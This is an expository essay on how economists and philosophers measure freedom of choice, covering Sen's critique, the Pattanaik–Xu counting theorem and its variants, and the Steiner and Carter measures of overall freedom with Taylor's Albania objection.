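# Measuring freedom of choice: whether options can be counted without judging their value

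## Ranking sets of options by the freedom they give

Economists and political philosophers have tried for some decades to measure freedom of choice by working out when one set of options gives a person more freedom than another. Their motive is partly practical. Governments and international agencies often use income to compare how well people live, and anyone who thinks the range of lives open to a person also matters needs a way to tell a wide range from a narrow one.

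Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, illustrates the problem with Jill, a graduate whose favourite occupation is civil engineering. In one situation, she chooses it from a broad array of attractive occupations. In the other, it is the only occupation open to her, and she takes it. Her job and salary are the same in both. Welfare economists, who assess how well off people are, usually look only at the option a person ends up with, so they value the two situations equally.

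The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1987) had already made this complaint about consumer theory in *Freedom of Choice*. A consumer's budget set contains every bundle of goods she can afford. If every bundle disappeared except the one she would have bought anyway, then by the standard theory she would be exactly as well off as before, although she would no longer have any choice. Sen thought this conclusion was easy to understand if having choices has no worth of its own, but he doubted that economists had good reason to assume so.

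### Opportunity and process

The process behind Jill's choice can also be flawed. In another version of Foster's story, she becomes a teacher after her society has removed civil engineering and most other occupations from her list as unsuitable for women. Foster calls this agenda manipulation. It is preference manipulation if a local chieftain pressured her until she went along with his wishes, and choice manipulation if an official made the choice for her. The process is flawed in all three cases, even if Jill would have become a teacher anyway.

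Sen calls this the process aspect of freedom. The opportunity aspect concerns what a person can choose from, assuming nobody has tampered with her options, wishes or decision. The two can overlap, since a society that bars Jill from some occupations interferes with her choice and also leaves her fewer options. Economists' proposed measures of freedom deal almost entirely with opportunity.

Some writers would deny that having few options is a lack of freedom, as long as nobody has taken any away. They hold what philosophers, following Isaiah Berlin, call a negative view of freedom, in which freedom is the absence of interference by other people or the state. Sen's counterexample is a man who goes hungry because wages are low, though nobody has stopped him from looking for better work, so his negative freedom is intact. The economist Frank Knight thought it a misuse of words to call a man unfree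 because he cannot afford something, and preferred to say that he lacks power. Sen replied that the label matters little as long as people give due weight to what the man lacks. In *Freedom of Opportunity*, a survey of the formal work, Ryan (2012) acknowledges that the theory takes the options as given and so ignores negative freedoms.

### Menus, rankings and axioms

Let X be the finite set of all options under consideration. An opportunity set, or menu, is any non-empty subset of X from which a person can choose exactly one option. This definition excludes many of the things people ordinarily call freedoms, such as the freedom to vote and the freedom to travel, because a person can use both on the same day. Jill's occupations fit the definition because she can choose only one. If she could build bridges by day and teach in the evening, that combination would be a further option on the menu.

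Anyone ranking menus must also decide what the options consist of. Economists usually fill the menu with bundles of goods. Sen objected that two people with identical bicycles have very different abilities to move about if one of them is disabled. He proposed filling the menu with "functionings", the things a person can do or be, such as being well nourished or moving about freely. A person's capability set is the set of functionings within her reach. Countries can rank differently by goods and by functionings. In 1984 South Africa had a national product of 2,340 dollars per head and a life expectancy of 54 years, while Sri Lanka had 360 dollars and 70 years. Sen treated life expectancy as a rough indicator of the freedom to live long, arguing that nearly everyone who can live longer chooses to. Jill's freedom can't be inferred this way, because her job reveals nothing about the other jobs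 she could have had, so measuring it requires looking at her menu.

A freedom ranking is a relation between menus. Write A ≽ B for "menu A gives at least as much freedom as menu B". Economists ask two things of it:

- It must be reflexive: every menu gives at least as much freedom as itself.
- It must be transitive: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

If A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, A gives strictly more freedom than B. If both hold, the menus give equal freedom. Foster does not require the ranking to be complete, so there may be pairs for which neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A holds. These pairs are unranked, which is different from giving equal freedom.

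The most cautious freedom ranking compares two menus only when one contains the other. Suppose there are three occupations, engineer, teacher and nurse. They make seven menus and twenty-one pairs of different menus. Inclusion ranks twelve of those pairs and leaves the other nine unranked, including the pair in which one menu offers teacher and nurse and the other offers only engineer.

Going further requires either more information or a stronger assumption. A preference ordering is a person's complete and consistent ranking of single options from best to worst, with ties allowed. The best-option rule uses Jill's ordering to compare menus by their best options, so A ≽ B exactly when A contains an option she likes at least as much as everything in B. Economists call this "indirect utility", because a budget is worth as much to a consumer as the best purchase it allows. The counting rule does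 not use her preferences and ranks the menu with more options as offering more freedom. If Jill likes engineering best, then teaching, then nursing, the three rankings give these results.

| Menus compared | Inclusion | Counting rule | Best-option rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer, teacher or nurse, against engineer only | More freedom | More freedom | Equal |
| Teacher or nurse, against engineer only | Unranked | More freedom | Less freedom |
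| Engineer only, against nurse only | Unranked | Equal | More freedom |

The top row is Jill's original case, and the best-option rule gives the same result as standard welfare economics. In the middle row, the counting rule ranks two jobs she likes less above the one she wants most.

The best-option rule also depends on who does the choosing. With an opportunity set, the person whose freedom is in question chooses, and she gets what she picks. Foster imagines menus from which chance or a mortal enemy picks instead. A longer menu can then hurt her, because a poor option lowers the average result if chance picks, and an enemy will pick the worst option. *Ranking Sets of Objects*, by Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, surveys rankings of sets built for several other purposes, including choice under complete uncertainty and the make-up of assemblies.

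An axiom is a condition imposed on a ranking. One example is that adding an option to a menu never reduces freedom. Foster thinks few people would dispute it, though he notes elsewhere that a longer menu leads to a better result only if the added options have some value and the trouble of deciding does not cancel the gain. Writers in this field propose a short list of axioms and then prove which rankings satisfy all of them. A large part of the method's appeal is that if only one ranking does, anyone who rejects it has to say which axiom is wrong.

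### Why an unchosen option might matter

Sen begins his objection to the standard view by challenging an inference. People often assume that a change in a person's menu cannot change her freedom unless it also changes what she chooses, which Sen calls a non sequitur. Jill's real interests may not suffer when the occupations she would have rejected disappear, but this concerns what her freedom is worth to her and leaves open how much freedom she has. Sen separates the extent of a person's freedom from its importance to her well-being, and both of these from its weight in judging what is good for society. A defender of the best-option rule can also use this distinction, since the rule might correctly measure the value of a menu without measuring how much freedom it gives.

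Freedom also has two kinds of value. It has instrumental value when it helps people get other things they want, and intrinsic value because having options is worth something apart from any better result. Sen's main example of instrumental value is India's free press, which reported starvation early and, together with the opposition parties, forced governments to act. After independence in 1947, India had several threats of famine but no actual famine. China's controlled press remained uncritical through the famine of 1958 to 1961, for which Sen quotes two estimates of deaths, 16.5 million and 29.5 million. Sen found both ways of valuing freedom on the left and on the right. Milton Friedman praised freedom for its "fecundity", while James Buchanan, another pro-market economist, denied that the general case for democratic procedures could rest on their results. Among socialists, Oskar Lange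 and Abba Lerner valued individual choice for its effects on the allocation of resources, and Marx, on Sen's reading, valued it for itself.

Sen gives two reasons why an option could be valuable even if nobody takes it. First, choosing is itself part of a good life, so a person who only ever receives what she would have chosen still misses something. Second, what a person is doing depends partly on her alternatives. A woman who skips meals when food is available is fasting, but if there were no food she would be starving while eating the same amount. Taking away the food therefore takes away her ability to fast, even though she was not going to eat it.

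The fasting example is strong evidence that some rejected options matter, but it gives no reason to think that all of them do, or that they matter equally. A person is fasting rather than starving only if they could eat, and they still could if a shop stopped selling one of its many kinds of bread.

Sen also formalizes the idea. Write x/S for "choosing x from menu S". If the menu shrinks to T, the person who still takes x now has x/T, and she may well value that less. Sen accepts that this conflicts with a common requirement in economics, that a person who picks x from a large menu should also pick x from any smaller menu that still contains it. He imagines a reader who prefers *The Times* to every other paper until the government forbids the others, and who then reads something else in protest. The reader breaks the requirement for a sensible reason. If the options are rewritten as x/S,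 he no longer breaks it, but only because, as Sen observes, the requirement then rules nothing out, since no option ever appears on two menus. The notation records that the alternatives matter, but a measure of freedom would also have to quantify how much.

People also have an instrumental reason to want options they may never take, because they may not yet know what they will want. If Jill is undecided between teaching and engineering, a menu with both protects her against changing her mind.

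### From 1982 to the axiomatic work

The formal literature is fairly young. *Evaluating choice* (Jones and Sugden, 1982) is among the earliest works cited in it. Arlegi and Dimitrov list it with the formal analyses of the value of freedom of choice, most of which came a decade or more later. Gaballo and Savaglio (2013) cite it in connection with a case about variety. A state could force its citizens into very different lives whatever their own wishes, and society would then be full of variety although nobody had any freedom of choice.

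Sen gave his lecture in Copenhagen in August 1987 and published it as *Freedom of choice* in the *European Economic Review* (Sen 1988). He returned to the subject in 1991. By then the axiomatic work had begun with *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), in which Pattanaik and Xu proposed three plausible axioms and proved that only the counting rule satisfies them all. Few people wanted that result, and much of the later work attempts to avoid it. The papers that Bervoets picks out as representative, by Kenneth Arrow and others, all date from 1990 to 1998.

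Sugden (1998), in *The Metric of Opportunity*, describes a long tradition of judging social arrangements by how far they satisfy people's preferences, and a growing body of opinion that would judge them by the opportunities open to each person. *Preferences versus opportunities*, a more recent paper on the foundations of welfare economics, shows that this wider dispute continues. Some of those who favour opportunities do so because people's choices often fail to reveal stable and consistent preferences. If they are right, the best-option rule faces a difficulty, because it requires a preference ordering.

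### What a measure may take into account

The main disagreement is over what information about options a measure of freedom may use. Foster sorts the rankings by whether they use no preference ordering, one or several. He sees few good rankings that use none, because ranking by inclusion leaves too many pairs of sets unranked and counting options seems to him profoundly arbitrary.

The counting rule uses only the number of options. Some philosophers instead measure how much action is possible for a person, and deliberately leave out how good any of it is. Others count options only so far as they differ, so they must say, for each pair, whether the two are too alike to count as two. Economists who keep to the best-option rule rely on the chooser's own preference ordering. The remaining position relies on possible preferences, the orderings that a person might come to have or could reasonably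 have. On that view, teaching belongs on Jill's menu because she might yet want to teach, and an occupation that she could never want adds nothing.

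## Counting options: the Pattanaik–Xu theorem

The main argument for the counting rule is a theorem that Pattanaik and Xu derived in 1990 from three axioms, each of which looks hard to reject.

### The axioms

A ≻ B means that menu A gives strictly more freedom than menu B, and A ~ B means that the two give equal freedom. Braces enclose the options on a menu, so {engineer, teacher} is the menu with those two occupations.

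1. Indifference between no-choice situations, or the no-choice axiom for short: {x} ~ {y} for any options x and y. All menus with a single option give equal freedom.
2. Strict monotonicity: {x, y} ≻ {x} for any two different options x and y. Two options give more freedom than one of them alone.
3. Independence: if x is on neither A nor B, then A ≽ B exactly when A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}. Adding the same new option to both menus, or removing it from both, keeps their ranking.

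In *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, van Hees (2004) explains that the no-choice axiom reflects the idea that a person with only one option has no real choice, whatever the option is. Strict monotonicity reflects the idea that a second option widens what she can do. Independence reflects the idea that what two menus share should not affect how they compare. If nursing is added to two graduates' menus, neither graduate gains freedom relative to the other. Foster points out that economists make a similar assumption when they represent a person's preferences as a sum of separate parts.

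Jones and Sugden used the no-choice axiom in 1982 under the name "principle of no choice". Barberà and colleagues report that Pattanaik and Xu reintroduced it without knowing of the earlier paper.

Each axiom covers very little by itself. The no-choice axiom and strict monotonicity concern only menus of one or two options, and independence compares no menus until some other axiom has supplied a ranking to extend. None of them refers to what the options are. Together with reflexivity and transitivity, however, they settle everything. If |A| is the number of options on menu A, the theorem is that a freedom ranking meets all three axioms if and only if

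A ≽ B exactly when |A| ≥ |B|.

### The proof

With three occupations, engineer, teacher and nurse, ranking by inclusion left nine of the twenty-one pairs of menus unranked. The axioms rank all nine. The no-choice axiom makes the three one-job menus equal, which covers three pairs. Independence covers three more by making the two-job menus equal. For instance, adding nurse to both {engineer} and {teacher} gives {engineer, nurse} ~ {teacher, nurse}. The last three pairs each compare one job with the other two. For example, strict monotonicity gives {teacher, nurse} ≻ {teacher}, and the no-choice axiom gives {teacher} ~ {engineer}, so {teacher, nurse} ≻ {engineer}.

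Comparing two-job menus that have no job in common takes one more step. Suppose Jill would love to be an engineer or a teacher and would hate to be a clerk, a porter or a driver.

1. {clerk} ~ {engineer} by the no-choice axiom. Adding porter to both gives {clerk, porter} ~ {engineer, porter} by independence.
2. {porter} ~ {teacher} by the no-choice axiom. Adding engineer to both gives {engineer, porter} ~ {engineer, teacher} by independence.
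3. Transitivity then gives {clerk, porter} ~ {engineer, teacher}.
4. {clerk, driver} ≻ {clerk} by strict monotonicity. Adding porter to both gives {clerk, porter, driver} ≻ {clerk, porter}. Independence preserves strict rankings because it works in both directions: if adding porter had produced a tie, there would have been a tie before.
5. Transitivity gives {clerk, porter, driver} ≻ {engineer, teacher}.

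So three jobs Jill would hate give her more freedom than two she would love. No step depends on her opinion of the jobs, so the result would be the same if she loved clerking and hated engineering.

Barberà and colleagues prove the general case by induction on menu size. Suppose all menus of n options give equal freedom, as they do for n = 1 by the no-choice axiom, and let A and B be menus of n + 1 options. If A and B share an option, removing it from both leaves two menus of n options, which give equal freedom by assumption. By independence, A and B then give equal freedom too. If A and B share nothing, replacing one of B's options with one of A's produces a menu that shares at least one option with each. This menu gives the same freedom as A and as B, so A ~ B by transitivity.

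Now suppose A has more options than B. Let F be a smaller menu drawn from A with as many options as B, so that F ~ B. By strict monotonicity and independence, adding each remaining option of A to F gives a strictly better menu. Hence A ≻ F ~ B, and so A ≻ B. One can easily check that the counting rule meets the three axioms.

Completeness, the property that every pair of menus is comparable, follows from the axioms and need not be assumed. The no-choice axiom makes all one-option menus comparable, and independence extends those comparisons to larger menus. Barberà and colleagues show that reflexivity also follows from the axioms.

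The result does not depend on the exact wording of independence either. Van Hees derives the counting rule by assuming instead that adding any one new option to a menu gives as much freedom as adding any other. He must then also assume that adding an option to a menu of any size increases freedom, whereas Pattanaik and Xu assume this only for menus of one option.

### Foster's weaker axioms

Foster asked how much of the theorem holds under weaker axioms. He began with strict monotonicity, which implies that a second option, even a poor one, always adds freedom. Weak monotonicity, {x, y} ≽ {x}, requires only that the second option does not reduce freedom.

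If weak monotonicity replaces strict monotonicity and the other two axioms are kept, only two rankings remain: the counting rule and the trivial ranking, on which all menus give equal freedom. If {engineer, teacher} gives strictly more freedom than {teacher}, then every two-job menu gives more than every one-job menu, because menus of the same size give equal freedom. This restores strict monotonicity, so the ranking must be the counting rule. If {engineer, teacher} and {teacher} give equal freedom, then so do all one-job and two-job menus, and independence extends the tie to menus of all sizes.

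Foster next weakened independence. He considers it fundamental to the idea of freedom that adding the same option to two ranked menus should not reverse their ranking or make them impossible to compare. He is much less happy with the converse, that removing a shared option also preserves the ranking. Suppose someone thinks {teacher} gives Jill more freedom than {nurse}, but that the menus become equal once both include engineering, since she would then become an engineer anyway. Independence forbids this combination of views, because removing engineering would turn a tie into a strict ranking. Foster's weaker condition, one-way independence, allows it because it covers only adding options.

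With the no-choice axiom, weak monotonicity and one-way independence, the rankings that survive are the capped counts. A capped count ranks menus by the number of options up to some limit k and ignores the rest:

A ≽ B exactly when min(|A|, k) ≥ min(|B|, k).

If k is 3, menus of three, four and thirty jobs give equal freedom, and more than a menu of two. If k is 1, all menus give equal freedom. If k is n, the number of options in the whole set X, no menu exceeds the cap, so the result is the ordinary counting rule.

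To prove this, let k be the smallest number of options with which a menu gives as much freedom as X itself. Options beyond k add no freedom, but each option up to k must add some. If menus of some size below k tied with menus one option larger, one-way independence would extend the tie to larger and larger menus, until menus of k − 1 options tied with menus of k. Then k would not be the smallest such number.

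The table lists the rankings that each combination leaves, assuming the no-choice axiom throughout.

| | One-way independence | Two-way independence |
|---|---|---|
| Weak monotonicity | Counts capped at any k from 1 to n | Counting rule, or all menus equal |
| Strict monotonicity | Counts capped at any k from 2 to n | Counting rule |

A capped count fits the view that people need enough options and gain nothing from having more. But like the counting rule, it takes no account of which options they are. With a cap of three, clerk, porter and driver are enough for Jill. Foster concludes that the no-choice axiom is the main source of the result, since weakening the other two axioms still allows only rules that count options in some way.

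Dropping the no-choice axiom and keeping the other two at full strength supports the same conclusion. Klemisch-Ahlert's *Freedom of choice* (1993) gives each option a positive weight and ranks menus by total weight. If engineer weighs 5, teacher 3 and nurse 1, then {engineer} gives more freedom than {teacher, nurse}, by 5 to 4. Every such ranking satisfies strict monotonicity and independence, and the counting rule is the special case in which all the weights are equal.

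She also proves that if neither of two menus contains the other, some weights rank the first higher and others rank the second higher. All the weighted rankings therefore agree only when one menu contains the other. Without the no-choice axiom, strict monotonicity and independence imply no comparisons beyond those in the cautious ranking that left nine pairs unranked.

Klemisch-Ahlert suggests that options that are unacceptable on grounds such as human rights could be given low weights. She would not treat a menu whose only option is a life with enough food and basic liberties as equal to one whose only option is starvation under severe restrictions. Barberà and colleagues describe a different argument for weights, by Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy, who consider several people competing for scarce options. They assume that everyone's menus fall under the same complete ranking, that a menu always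 gives more freedom than any smaller menu it contains, and that merely reallocating options among people cannot give all of them more freedom. These assumptions imply that options can be given weights whose totals reproduce the ranking. The proof shows only that such weights exist, so someone still has to decide how much weight engineering should have relative to nursing.

Foster's conclusion depends on one-way independence, which he is too quick to call uncontroversial. Someone who thinks that a red car adds less freedom to {blue car} than to {train} rejects one-way independence, and can keep the no-choice axiom without having to rank menus by counting options. The no-choice axiom is mainly responsible for the counting result only for people who agree that an option adds the same freedom whatever is already on the menu, or at least that the amounts never differ enough to upset a ranking.

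### Why anyone would count

The best argument for the counting rule comes from an interest in freedom for its own sake. Pattanaik and Xu wanted to measure one part of freedom's intrinsic value, the opportunity to choose, and Klemisch-Ahlert reports that they thought this value should not depend on how much utility the options bring. If a measure of Jill's freedom rises whenever her options improve, it is partly a measure of how well off she is likely to be. Economists already have the best-option rule for that, and leaving out the quality of the options keeps the measure of freedom separate from the measure of welfare.

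Seen this way, the no-choice axiom is easier to accept. It implies only that Jill has no choice whether she is forced to work as a clerk or as an engineer. Someone can agree with that and still much prefer that she be forced into engineering. Barberà and colleagues distinguish the volume of options on a menu from their significance, and for a finite menu the number of options is the simplest measure of volume.

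The intrinsic value of choice does not fully justify strict monotonicity, though. Barberà and colleagues find the clearest statement of that value in the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that people give their lives meaning by shaping them according to an overall plan. An extra occupation may well help Jill do that, but it is hard to see how a second, nearly identical clerking job would. A person can value choice for its own sake and still think that some additions to a menu give her no more choice.

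A second defence of the counting rule requires no view about intrinsic value. Foster observes that we can often see how many options people have without knowing how good the options are. An official's records might show that school-leavers can enter fourteen occupations in one district and nine in another, without naming or otherwise distinguishing the occupations. The official then has no ground for ranking any one-option menu above another. If the official therefore accepts the no-choice axiom, along with weak monotonicity and one-way independence, the only possible rankings are the counting rule, a capped count and the trivial ranking. Foster thinks the complaint that these rankings ignore other aspects of freedom has little force when no information about those aspects is available.

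An observer who knows the occupations but not the chooser reaches much the same result. Suppose the observer has no idea how Jill ranks engineering, teaching and nursing, and treats every order as equally likely. Her favourite scores 3 points, the next 2 and the last 1, and a menu's value is the score of its best job, averaged over the possible orders. A menu of one job is then worth 2 points. A menu of two is worth 2⅔, because it includes her favourite two times in three and otherwise offers her second choice. All three jobs together are worth 3. This ranks the menus by size, as the counting rule does. Foster notes that a rule of Kenneth Arrow's, which also averages over possible preferences, can reduce to counting when all the orderings are equally likely. However, the second job adds ⅔ of a point and the third only ⅓, so the calculation supports the counting rule's ranking of menus but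 not the idea that each option adds the same amount.

The defence of counting from intrinsic value differs from the defence from missing information. The first holds that quality is irrelevant to how much choice a person has, so finding out what Jill wants should change nothing. The second assumes only that quality is unknown, so it no longer applies once someone asks her. Foster believes that information about preferences is readily available in practice, and that supporters of the no-choice axiom should explain why a measure of freedom should ignore it. For anyone an observer can question, then, the case for counting has to rest on intrinsic value.

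### Which axiom each complaint attacks

Pattanaik and Xu did not recommend the rule they derived. The summary of their paper calls it "the naive principle of simply counting the number of available options". According to van Hees, they regarded the theorem as a sort of impossibility result, since such a naive rule meant that at least one of the axioms had to be rejected. They blamed the independence axiom because it ignores how similar the options are.

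Van Hees made that criticism more exact. He replaced the independence axiom with one that depends on the distance between options. If two menus offer equal freedom, a new option adds more to the menu from which it differs more. The counting rule satisfies this axiom only if every pair of options is equally far apart. Anyone who accepts the axiom and still ranks menus by counting must therefore hold that teaching jobs in two neighbouring schools differ from each other as much as either differs from an engineering job.

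Sen criticized the no-choice axiom, arguing that a person's freedom cannot be separated from what she wants. He also objected to strict monotonicity, since an option she would never want seems to add nothing to her freedom. Walter Bossert, as Foster mentions, objected that the theorem assumes people have complete control over what they end up with. If there is any chance of getting a bad option by accident, adding one to the menu can do harm, so even weak monotonicity is open to doubt.

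Foster's results show that a critic who objects to counting worthless options cannot solve the problem by weakening strict monotonicity alone. If the no-choice axiom and two-way independence still hold, and one option adds nothing to one single-option menu, then no option adds anything to any menu. The natural remedy is to drop the no-choice axiom and weight the options, giving worthless ones a weight of zero so that they add nothing while the others still count.

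Weights cannot account for near-duplicates. An option's weight is the same whatever else is on the menu, but the complaint about the red car is that its contribution depends on whether the menu already includes a blue one. Giving every car a low weight would undervalue the first car on a menu that otherwise offers only a train. A ranking that allows for duplicates therefore has to violate independence, as Pattanaik and Xu thought. The two complaints about the counting rule call for different changes, and accepting one gives no reason to accept the other.

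Other objections concern the theorem's underlying assumptions. Barberà and colleagues consider a man who cannot become a football player, either because the state has banned black people from playing or because he has a physical handicap. They think one could argue that the ban takes away more freedom. His menu is the same in both cases, so no ranking of menus can reflect the difference, whichever axioms it satisfies.

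The theorem also assumes that the set of options is finite, which rules out the consumer's budget set, the standard example in economics. A shopper who can buy any quantity of flour up to one kilogram has infinitely many options, and so does a shopper who can buy up to two. Counting therefore cannot rank the second menu above the first. Pattanaik and Xu later proposed four conditions for ranking menus of this kind. Ranking by volume meets all four, one of which implies the no-choice axiom. With flour alone, volume is length, so the second shopper has more freedom. With flour and oil, volume is area, so a shopper who can buy any amount of flour but no oil has a menu with an area of zero, the same as a shopper who has no choice.

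## Measuring the amount of possible action, whatever its worth

Three political philosophers, Hillel Steiner, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, have tried to extend the idea of ranking by volume from a shopper's flour and oil to a person's whole life. They want to measure how much room she has to act, and Steiner and Carter want to do so without judging whether any of the possible actions is worth doing. Their measures have to include freedoms that are not on a menu, such as the freedom to vote or to travel. Each of these is a specific freedom, the freedom to do one particular thing. A person's overall freedom is how free she is on the whole.

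All three philosophers hold what they call the pure negative conception of freedom, on which a person is unfree to do something if and only if other people prevent her, or would prevent her if she tried. Steiner is especially strict about what counts as prevention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) gives the example of a robber who demands your money or your life. You can still refuse, so the threat alone does not make you unfree to keep the money. If you refuse and the robber kills you, you lose a great many freedoms at once.

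The definition does not depend on what the person wants. If being free meant being able to do what one wants, a slave could become free by giving up the wish to leave.

### Steiner's ratio

In *Of Liberty*, a collection from 1983, Steiner published *How Free*, an essay that went online in 2010. He observed that historians and journalists constantly describe one person as freer than another, and that hardly anyone objects. Yet people hesitate over such judgements too, which he took as a sign of a philosophical puzzle. His solution was a ratio. If F is the number of actions a person is free to do and U is the number that other people prevent, then

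overall freedom = F / (F + U).

Suppose a villager is free to do 12 things and other people prevent 4 more. Her score is 12/16, or 0.75. If the authorities then forbid and physically block 4 of the 12, her score falls to 8/16, or 0.5.

Steiner used a ratio because he thought that freedom is a relation between people and that counting only what someone can do measures just ability. The average member of an advanced society can do more than someone in a poorer one, but other people also stop him from doing more things that he could otherwise do. In Steiner's view, a measure of freedom must take those prevented actions into account.

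Counting only the prevented actions would be no better. In *Freedom and its Distribution*, Schmidt (2013) compares two people. Reckless officials have left a member of a small Amazonian community free to do 5 things and unfree to do 15. A well-off city resident is free to do 10,000 things and unfree to do 16. If only prevented actions count, the city resident is slightly less free. Steiner's ratio gives the Amazonian 0.25 and the city resident 0.998, which is surely the right order.

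The ratio also gives odd results. Suppose a city-dweller can do 90 things and other people prevent him from doing another 60. He scores 0.6, so he counts as less free than the villager, who can do only 12 things. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether freedom is how much a person can do or the share of what she could have done that other people have left open to her.

### Carter's grid

In his book *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), Carter kept the ratio but changed what goes into it. A person who moves her arm may also be working a pump and filling a tank, and if each description counts as a separate action, the count never ends. Carter therefore measures regions of space and time, using a grid that divides space into equal blocks and time into equal intervals. Jill's freedom then depends on which blocks her body, and the objects she moves, could occupy in each interval. Schmidt gives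 the example of a prisoner who spends a day in a cell of eight cubic metres and can occupy less space than one in a cell of sixteen, although both cells contain infinitely many points.

Nobody could carry out this measurement for a real person. Kramer, who uses a similar grid, does not think this matters, because the purpose is to show that the idea of overall freedom is coherent. Schmidt adds that anyone who builds a rough, usable index needs to know what it is meant to approximate. The grid has no single correct block size. Finer blocks give a more precise figure, and how much precision is needed depends on the purpose of the comparison.

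Carter's other change was to count sets of actions that a person can perform together, which philosophers call compossible actions. A woman who can have a child or pursue a career, but not both, has less freedom than a woman who can do both, a difference that counting each action separately would miss.

Schmidt describes a person who has three possible actions in the morning and three in the afternoon. In one version, each morning action leads to a single afternoon action, so only three combinations are possible. In the other, she can follow any morning action with any afternoon action, so nine are possible. Steiner's method counts six actions in both versions, while Carter's counts three in the first and nine in the second, which makes Carter's clearly better on this point.

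Carter also thought the grid could handle near-duplicate options without a special rule about variety. A red car and a blue car mostly let their owner do the same things, whereas a car and a train take her to different places, so the grid should measure more possible action for the car and train.

Kramer found that this reply clashes with Carter's own method. Suppose a woman can cycle to the swimming pool by one route and swim there. If she gains a second route to the same pool, she has two combinations, route one with swimming and route two with swimming. If she instead gains a route to a leisure centre, where she can play a laser game, she also has two. The leisure centre adds more variety, but Carter's count is the same.

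Schmidt's fix is to divide a life into short stretches, count the combinations within each, and add the results. Suppose the woman then does one more thing, such as going home.

- With two routes to the pool, there are two combinations in the first stretch and one in the second (swimming, then going home), which makes three.
- With the leisure centre, there are two in the first stretch and two in the second, which makes four.

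The repair also handles the case of a person who lies tied to a bed for eighty years and then has a trillion options for her last two minutes. Counting whole-life combinations would make her as free as someone who has a trillion ways to live spread over eighty years. But neither version of the method deals well with two nearly identical clerking jobs in different buildings. The jobs occupy different blocks of the grid, so they count as different actions, and they continue to count separately if they lead to different evenings. The grid records where things happen, but people who complain that two jobs are the same usually aren't talking about location.

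### Why anyone would want an overall figure

Some liberals think measuring overall freedom is unnecessary. Ronald Dworkin, and John Rawls in his later work, treat talk of equal or maximum freedom as shorthand for an adequate list of particular liberties, such as those of speech and worship. Other values determine what goes on the list. Will Kymlicka also thinks that only specific freedoms matter, and he doubts that anyone can add them up. If they are right, asking how free Jill is overall is like asking how much furniture she has when we only need to know whether she has a bed and a table.

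Carter replies that freedom has "non-specific" value, meaning that the good done by particular instances of freedom does not account for all of its value. Jill, for example, has reason to want another thousand pounds before she knows what she will buy, and a list of the purchases she has in mind would leave out part of that reason. Similarly, she may have reason to want more freedom before she knows how she will use it. Liberals who want to increase freedom, or to share it equally, seem to treat it as this kind of good, and if so they need some idea of how much of it there is.

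The disagreement is about whether people have reasons to want freedoms they cannot yet name. They surely have some, since people often do not know what they will want. Dworkin's list would have to include a liberty to do things not on the list, and would then start to resemble overall freedom.

Carter's claim that non-specific value requires a value-free measure is less clearly right. Schmidt imagines a benevolent dictator choosing which drinks to offer people whose individual tastes he doesn't know. He knows that most people prefer juice to muddy water, so he will value a set with juice more highly than one with muddy water in its place. The set's value doesn't reduce to the value of the drink any one person takes, but it still depends on which drinks the set contains. This weakens Carter's inference considerably, because uncertainty about future wants is among the strongest reasons for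 valuing freedom as such, and it rarely amounts to complete ignorance. The defence of the counting rule that appealed to missing information had the same weakness.

Carter's *Interpersonal Comparisons of Freedom* gives a better argument for leaving values out of the measure. Several writers treat whether a person is free to do a particular thing as a purely factual question, but think that her overall degree of freedom depends on values. Carter warns that this creates serious problems when we compare different people. If a monk's freedom depends on weights that suit the monk, and a racing driver's on weights that suit the driver, we have no common scale for judging which of them is freer, whereas cubic metres and hours are the same for both.

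### Albania and the traffic lights

Charles Taylor's 1979 essay *What's wrong with negative liberty* contains the best-known objection to measuring freedom by amount. Communist Albania had abolished religion, but it had few traffic lights, while Londoners met them every day. Only a minority of Londoners worshipped in public, and mostly once a week. So if one adds up the acts that each state restricts, Britain may well restrict more, and Albania would count as freer. Taylor thought this absurd and concluded that nobody can compare the freedom of two societies without judging which purposes matter.

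Carter replies that a ban on religion blocks far more action than a red light does. His argument relies on combinations of actions. A law doesn't usually make the forbidden act impossible, so on the pure negative view a person who would be imprisoned for worshipping is still free to worship, but not to worship and then spend the next day at home. By removing such combinations, the law reduces her overall freedom, although she keeps each specific freedom taken separately.

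Suppose a woman can choose among four activities each day, one of which is worship. Over three days, with no restrictions, she has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible sequences. Now suppose the state imprisons anyone who worships, starting the next day, and prison offers only one activity. She still has the 27 sequences without worship, plus 1 in which she worships on the first day, 3 in which she worships on the second day after any of the other three activities, and 9 in which she worships on the third. That makes 40, so the law has removed 24 of the 64 sequences, and her score on Carter's ratio is 40/64, or 0.625.

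Running a red light also leads to a punishment, but a mild one. If the fine uses up the money she needed for just one of the next day's other activities, 56 of the 64 sequences remain and the score is 0.875. A driver who waits for green loses a minute, which is too short to appear on this grid.

The pure negative view also answers one step in Taylor's argument. He relied on the small number of people who worship, but on this view an unbeliever loses as many sequences as a believer, because her wants don't affect what the state would stop her from doing. If the ban covers everyone, every Albanian loses sequences every day. A state that abolishes religion presumably also has to police meetings, books and buildings, which would add to the total. Carter can therefore reasonably claim that his measure need not rank Albania above Britain.

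The trouble is how it reaches this result. If the law in the three-day example banned juggling instead of worship, with the same prison sentence, it would again leave 40 of the 64 sequences. The result depends on how long and harsh the punishment is and how much time and space the forbidden activity takes up, not on whether that activity is worship. By the same reasoning, a state that punished worship with a small fine would be hardly less free than one without the law. Taylor could accept the arithmetic and still say that Carter has reached the right conclusion about Albania by luck.

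Carter concedes something close to this in the case of speech. Speaking consists of small movements of the throat and mouth, so on his account freedom of speech by itself adds almost nothing to a person's overall freedom, although it may help to protect her other freedoms. Most people who value free speech would find this hard to accept, and so would most people who want to measure freedom to compare governments.

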